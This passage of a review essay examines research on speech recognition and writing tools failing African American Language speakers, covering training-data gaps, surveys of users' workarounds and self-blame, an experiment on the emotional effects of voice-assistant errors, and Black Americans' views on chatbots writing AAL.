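They were probably at least partly right about data. Koenecke and colleagues had already suspected that developers trained their recognizers on too little speech by Black people. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, provide more direct evidence in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*. They tested recognizers on requests to a voice assistant from January to May 2021, just before the interviews. They looked at ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to the same census category and picked the category with the worst results. They did not say which category it was, so it may not have been a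 racial one.

The group covered 431 ZIP codes and supplied 0.8% of the training data. Its word error rate was 56.3% higher than everyone else's. When the researchers raised its share of the training data more than tenfold, to 9%, the gap narrowed only to 46.2%. The group's own error rate fell by 5%, equivalent to a drop from 16% to 15.2%.

When the researchers instead gave the recognizer information on whether each request came from one of the 431 ZIP codes, the gap fell further, to 38.5%, without any extra data. Dheram and colleagues suspected that ZIP codes were a poor guide to how people speak. A program that sorted the added recordings by sound assigned only 40% of them to the group.

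The group's share of the training data was also close to its share of the assistant's use, about 1% of the hours of speech. The recognizer could do badly with these users even if nobody had left them out, because a small group's proportional share of the data may still be too little.

The people who transcribed the recordings also had trouble. Three transcribers listened to each request, and all three disagreed on 26.2% of the group's requests, compared with 16.9% of the others. A recognizer trained on faulty transcripts will learn some of their errors. Participants did not mention this possible cause, but it fits with the poor results of Philadelphia's court reporters on AAL.

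There is less evidence about whether developers' backgrounds affect the systems they build. For the doctoral dissertation *Methods of Designing Justice-oriented Interactive AI Systems*, Cunningham (2024) surveyed 47 people who worked on language data or did research in the field. Of these, 96% thought that the demographic background of the people who produce a dataset could affect the result. Yet 28 said that seeking diverse data did not apply to their role or was not a factor in it. Twenty respondents were Black, which makes the group unusual for the industry. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether more diverse teams build more accurate systems.

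P7 doubted that having Black people present would give them influence, and there is some support for this view. One respondent to Cunningham's survey worried that researchers would dismiss community members who helped label data. In a follow-up discussion, a participant said companies treat labeling as low-skill contract work. The Apple employee in Ruha Benjamin's story gained no influence from being on the Siri team.

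This doubt also matters for the other main recommendation by Cunningham and colleagues, who urge developers to improve language technology for speakers of underrepresented varieties and, at a minimum, to involve them in its design. The interviewer asked participants whether they wanted to be involved, what their communities could gain, what an ideal partnership would look like and what worried them about it. The paper reports that participants saw exclusion as a cause of the failures, but it reports no theme based on their answers to these questions, so readers don't learn what kind of involvement participants would have accepted.

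Cunningham has since put more emphasis on who makes decisions about speech recognition. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a 2025 review by Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, examined 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition for AAL and similar varieties. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from human-computer interaction and two from linguistics. The review calls for AAL speakers to be better represented in the data and to have a say in how companies govern, design and evaluate speech recognition.

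## What surveys, diaries, experiments and new data add

The 2024 interviews showed that some AAL speakers change their speech for a machine, ask others to talk to it or give up on it, but not how common any of this is. Liang and Wassink provide rough numbers from a survey of 215 speakers of four underrepresented varieties of English, carried out between July 2023 and August 2025 in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Building on the 2024 study's idea of invisible labor, they asked people what they do when they have trouble with voice recognition. The 86 participants in Atlanta, most of them Black, are the closest match to the 2024 interviewees. They could choose more than one answer.

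| What they do | Share in Atlanta |
|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 87.2% |
| Change how they speak, or code-switch | 58.1% |
| Just stop using it | 47.7% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16.3% |
| Ask another person to operate the device | 10.5% |

Asking someone else for help, which stood out in the interviews, was the least common answer. The other figures are harder to interpret. "Change how they speak" covers slowing down as well as switching to WME. The question was about fixing a problem, so it may miss people who use WME from the start. Liang and Wassink treat "I just stop using it" as giving up the technology altogether, but all their participants reported using voice technology regularly, so many may have meant that they give up on a particular request.

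Like the interviews, the survey has no WME speakers for comparison, so the 87.2% doesn't show an extra burden. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers recruited those in Atlanta at community centers and a conference of Black engineers. The survey also isn't fully independent of the 2024 study, because a University of Washington group led by Cunningham gave feedback on its design.

### Who gets the blame

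The 2024 interviewees mostly blamed the people who made the technology. Many of Liang and Wassink's participants, however, blamed themselves even though they knew that the system was at fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described always thinking "what am I doing wrong", but also said that it isn't the user's fault. A participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

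Liang and Wassink quote such remarks but don't count them. They say the Gulf Coast group, which included both Black participants and French Creole speakers, expressed the most self-blame. In Atlanta, 17.4% said they felt self-conscious about their speech when talking to voice technology, the lowest share of the four places, compared with 44.0% in Tucson. The survey therefore shows that some AAL speakers blame themselves, but not that most do.

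In an earlier diary study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) followed 30 African American users of voice technology for two weeks. Each time participants used it, they recorded what they were trying to do and how satisfied they were. They later re-created a bad experience on video. Diaries depend less on memory than interviews do, because people write the entries soon after the event.

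When the researchers asked what had caused the errors, five of the 30 participants blamed the way they had spoken, such as speaking too fast. Most blamed the technology, and nine said its makers hadn't designed it for accents or slang. Five is a small number, given that people could join the study only if they said they believed errors happened because of how they speak.

The different questions may explain much of the clash. The 2024 interviewer asked how technology failures were connected to bias in society, which encourages people to talk about companies. Liang and Wassink asked how it feels when a voice assistant makes mistakes, which encourages people to talk about themselves. The same person could honestly blame the company when asked the first question and describe feeling inadequate when asked the second.

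The diary study also gives mixed evidence on whether users see the failures as racial. Of the 30 participants, 28 had changed how they talked to get better results. The researchers asked these 28 whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group. Fifteen agreed, four were neutral and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that African Americans feel "othered" by voice technology, but about a third of the people they asked rejected the racial explanation for changing their speech.

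### Testing what errors do to people

None of these studies can separate the effect of errors from everything else in a person's life. Someone who remembers many failures may feel bad because of them, or may remember them because they already disliked the device. An experiment can help distinguish these explanations because researchers can decide who encounters the errors.

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 54 Black and 54 white users of voice technology. A microaggression is a small, often unintended slight against a member of a marginalized group. Each participant made a series of requests over Zoom to a fake voice assistant. A researcher played prepared answers in a synthetic voice, and the errors did not depend on how well the participant spoke.

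Participants were randomly assigned to a high-error or low-error group. Out of 14 requests, including three warm-ups, the high-error group heard five wrong answers and the low-error group heard one. In the high-error version, a request for "Hello" by Lionel Richie brought up Adele's song of the same name, and a 30-second timer ran for 13 seconds. Participants then filled in standard questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem, and rated the assistant.

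Black participants who heard more errors were more self-conscious than those who heard fewer. They also had a less positive mood and lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 in the low-error group. White participants rated it 5.06 with many errors and 4.77 with few, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors had little effect on White participants' other answers, except that their individual self-esteem fell, though less than it did among Black participants.

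Because the researchers assigned errors at random, the experiment is good evidence that errors caused the changes among Black participants. Interviews cannot show this. The experiment also suggests that equal accuracy might not mean equal harm, since both groups heard the same mistakes and reacted differently. Wenzel and colleagues think the errors reminded Black participants of other times when people had misunderstood or stereotyped them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers could not assign race at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, including how often their own devices had failed them.

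The result also applies to Black users in general, because Wenzel and colleagues did not select people who speak AAL. They measured feelings immediately after a single session, so the effect may not last. They based the high error rate on the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, in which recognizers got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, but in the experiment about 35% of the assistant's answers were wrong. These rates aren't equivalent, because an assistant can misunderstand a request after mishearing one word or understand it despite mishearing several. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm the real gap in accuracy causes.

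The drop in self-esteem fits Liang and Wassink's account of self-blame, although the questionnaires covered feelings and not fault. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that an assistant could help by taking responsibility. They cite a study by Cuadra and colleagues in which users responded better to "It seems like I made a mistake" than to "Sorry, I didn't get that". Cuadra and colleagues did not look at race.

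Another experiment recorded people's speech rather than relying on their own descriptions of it. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn, Mengesha and colleagues (2024) asked AAL speakers to imagine talking to a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), the participants were 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology. They spoke more slowly and with a flatter pitch to the imagined assistant.

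This confirms that people adjust their speech, but not that they switch to WME. Speakers of mainstream varieties also tend to slow down for machines. How often participants reported errors made no difference to how much they adjusted, which suggests a general habit of speaking differently to machines. That habit might continue even after a recognizer improves.

### How new the 2024 findings were

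Much of what participants in the 2024 study described was already in print. The diary study, published in November 2021, reported that Black users changed their speech, felt that the technology was made for someone else and retyped messages it got wrong. One participant suggested that companies "don't employ people from multicultural backgrounds".

Harrington and colleagues studied older Black adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (2022). According to the 2025 review by Cunningham and colleagues, the assistant's failures led these users to code-switch, hold back from speaking and distrust it. Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth considered the future of speech technology for the same group in *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults* (2023). Both papers cover people the 2024 study missed, since its oldest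 participant was 59.

The 2024 study still does more than repeat these papers' findings. Cunningham and colleagues had finished their interviews by September 2021, before any of these papers came out, so the participants could not have been repeating published findings. The study also covered writing tools as well as speech, and it used a familiar complaint to criticize how performance is measured, arguing that accuracy figures leave out the user's work.

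The same few people worked on many of these studies, so the agreement among the findings is a little less convincing. Harrington co-wrote the 2024 study and both papers on older adults. Mengesha worked on the 2020 audit, the diary study and the experiment on pitch. Researchers who share ideas and colleagues tend to ask similar questions. The experiment by Wenzel and colleagues is useful partly because it used a different method and could have found no effect.

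### Should a chatbot use AAL?

In 2021, the main complaint about writing tools was that they corrected AAL. Chatbots can now also write it. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use both kinds of tool. Participants spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs as if texting their best friend. After they discussed the program's corrections, the interviewer asked ChatGPT to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

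Participants had familiar complaints about the corrections. Several hated seeing a red line under their own names or those of other Black people. One said of such tools, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". Another worried that children would learn from them that there is only one way to speak. Yet many valued the same tools for making emails and job applications sound more professional, much like the 2024 interviewee who welcomed corrections at work.

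Participants disagreed about ChatGPT's attempts at AAL. One gave it an "A for effort". Another compared its writing to the way Black characters talked in "old 70's movies" and found it almost disrespectful for a program to continue a personal story in that voice. But the same person thought AI should be able to communicate in AAL where appropriate, without stereotypes. Two others said using AAL would make the tools more inclusive.

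The 2024 study had thirteen participants, recruited partly through the lead author's social media, so it can't show which view is more common. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how they would want AI to write in seven situations. The options included always using the mainstream variety, always using AAL, detecting the user's variety, and letting the user choose. Most answers favored either the mainstream variety or letting the user choose. Participants preferred the mainstream variety for email and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

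Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge passages by three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The raters, who did not know whether each passage came from a person or a model, found the models' AAL as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive.

This result may differ from the complaints about ChatGPT because the tests were different. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models two to five examples of real AAL to imitate, while Basoah and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the participant's own text. Sandoval's raters also judged a stranger's words, whereas Basoah's participants saw a machine impersonate them, and they might not have liked a better imitation any more. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote the 2024 study, also worked on Sandoval's survey. Its results suggest that users mainly want control over when AI uses AAL.

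### Does more AAL speech help?

The 2024 interviewees wanted more AAL in the data behind the technology, and many speakers are willing to provide it. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 61.9% of the Atlanta participants said they would give voice samples, 31.0% said they might if they had more information, and 7.1% refused. Atlanta had the lowest share of people who said yes, compared with 88.1% in Miami Beach. One Atlanta participant was willing to contribute but expected to be paid.

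In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether such speech could improve a recognizer for short spoken queries. Only 5% of the recognizer's original training data came from southern states, and a program the researchers had built to detect AAL found it in just 2% of that southern data. This supports the participants' belief that AAL was missing.

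The researchers used the detector, along with rough location data, to pick out about 8.5 million AAL-like clips from a much larger collection of queries. A bigger recognizer transcribed the clips, and the team used them to train the original recognizer further. They measured disparity relative to the mainstream error rate:

**Disparity = (AAL error rate − mainstream error rate) / mainstream error rate**

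The AAL error rate fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, or one fewer error in every 200 words, while the mainstream rate stayed at 5.2%. The disparity relative to the mainstream rate therefore fell from 25% (1.3 / 5.2) to 15.4% (0.8 / 5.2), which Garg and colleagues report as a 38.9% reduction.

They also tried the southern clips and the clips from the 70 largest metropolitan areas separately.

| Added AAL-like clips | Mainstream error rate | AAL error rate | Disparity |
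|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Large metropolitan areas, 5.5 million | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| South, 3 million | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| Both, 8.5 million | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |

The southern clips reduced AAL errors more than the larger metropolitan set did, so the choice of data matters as well as the amount. The southern clips alone produced the lowest disparity in the table, but both groups had higher error rates than with all the clips. The disparity was lower partly because the recognizer had become worse at mainstream speech. A company that aimed only at a small disparity could therefore choose a system that makes more errors for both groups.

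On a second set of test recordings, from the large metropolitan areas, the disparity fell by only 15.1%. The AAL error rate went from 6.6% to 6.4%, and the mainstream rate rose slightly. The same detector selected the training clips and the test clips in both sets. It found 94.7% of the AAL in a check of 100 clips but only 30.6% in a fuller set. The tests may therefore be a poor measure of performance on AAL that the detector does not recognize.

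The improvement was modest, like the one Amazon's researchers got by adding data from a poorly served group. Both companies mostly used what people had already said to their products, and such data can contain little natural AAL because speakers code-switch.

### Who controls the recordings

Google has partnered with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, to try to collect more natural speech. The partnership also changes who owns the data. In their 2025 review, Cunningham and colleagues say that historically Black institutions keep control of the data, and they treat the project as a model for others.

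Controlling the recordings gives these institutions a say in who uses them and on what terms, but not, by itself, in how a company tests its recognizer or whether it releases one that still works badly for AAL speakers. To give communities that power too, the review proposes that communities help set a system's goals before technical work starts, and that permanent oversight bodies have authority over retraining the system or withdrawing it from use.

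None of the machine learning and language processing papers among the 44 in the review used a community-led audit or let the people affected define what counts as fair. The review covered only academic literature, so it could have missed audits that community groups published themselves. Still, researchers have tested whether more data helps, with modest results, but hardly anyone has tried giving the people affected more control.
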